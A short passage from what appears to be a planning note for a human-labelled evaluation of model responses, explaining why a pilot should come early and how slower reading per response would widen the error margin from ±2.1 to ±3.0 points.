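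The pilot should come early enough to change the plan before the labels are paid for. If reading turns out to take 30 minutes per response, the same 133 hours would cover ten claims from each of 133 responses, and the margin would rise from ±2.1 to ±3.0 points, which may be too wide to tell two similar models apart.
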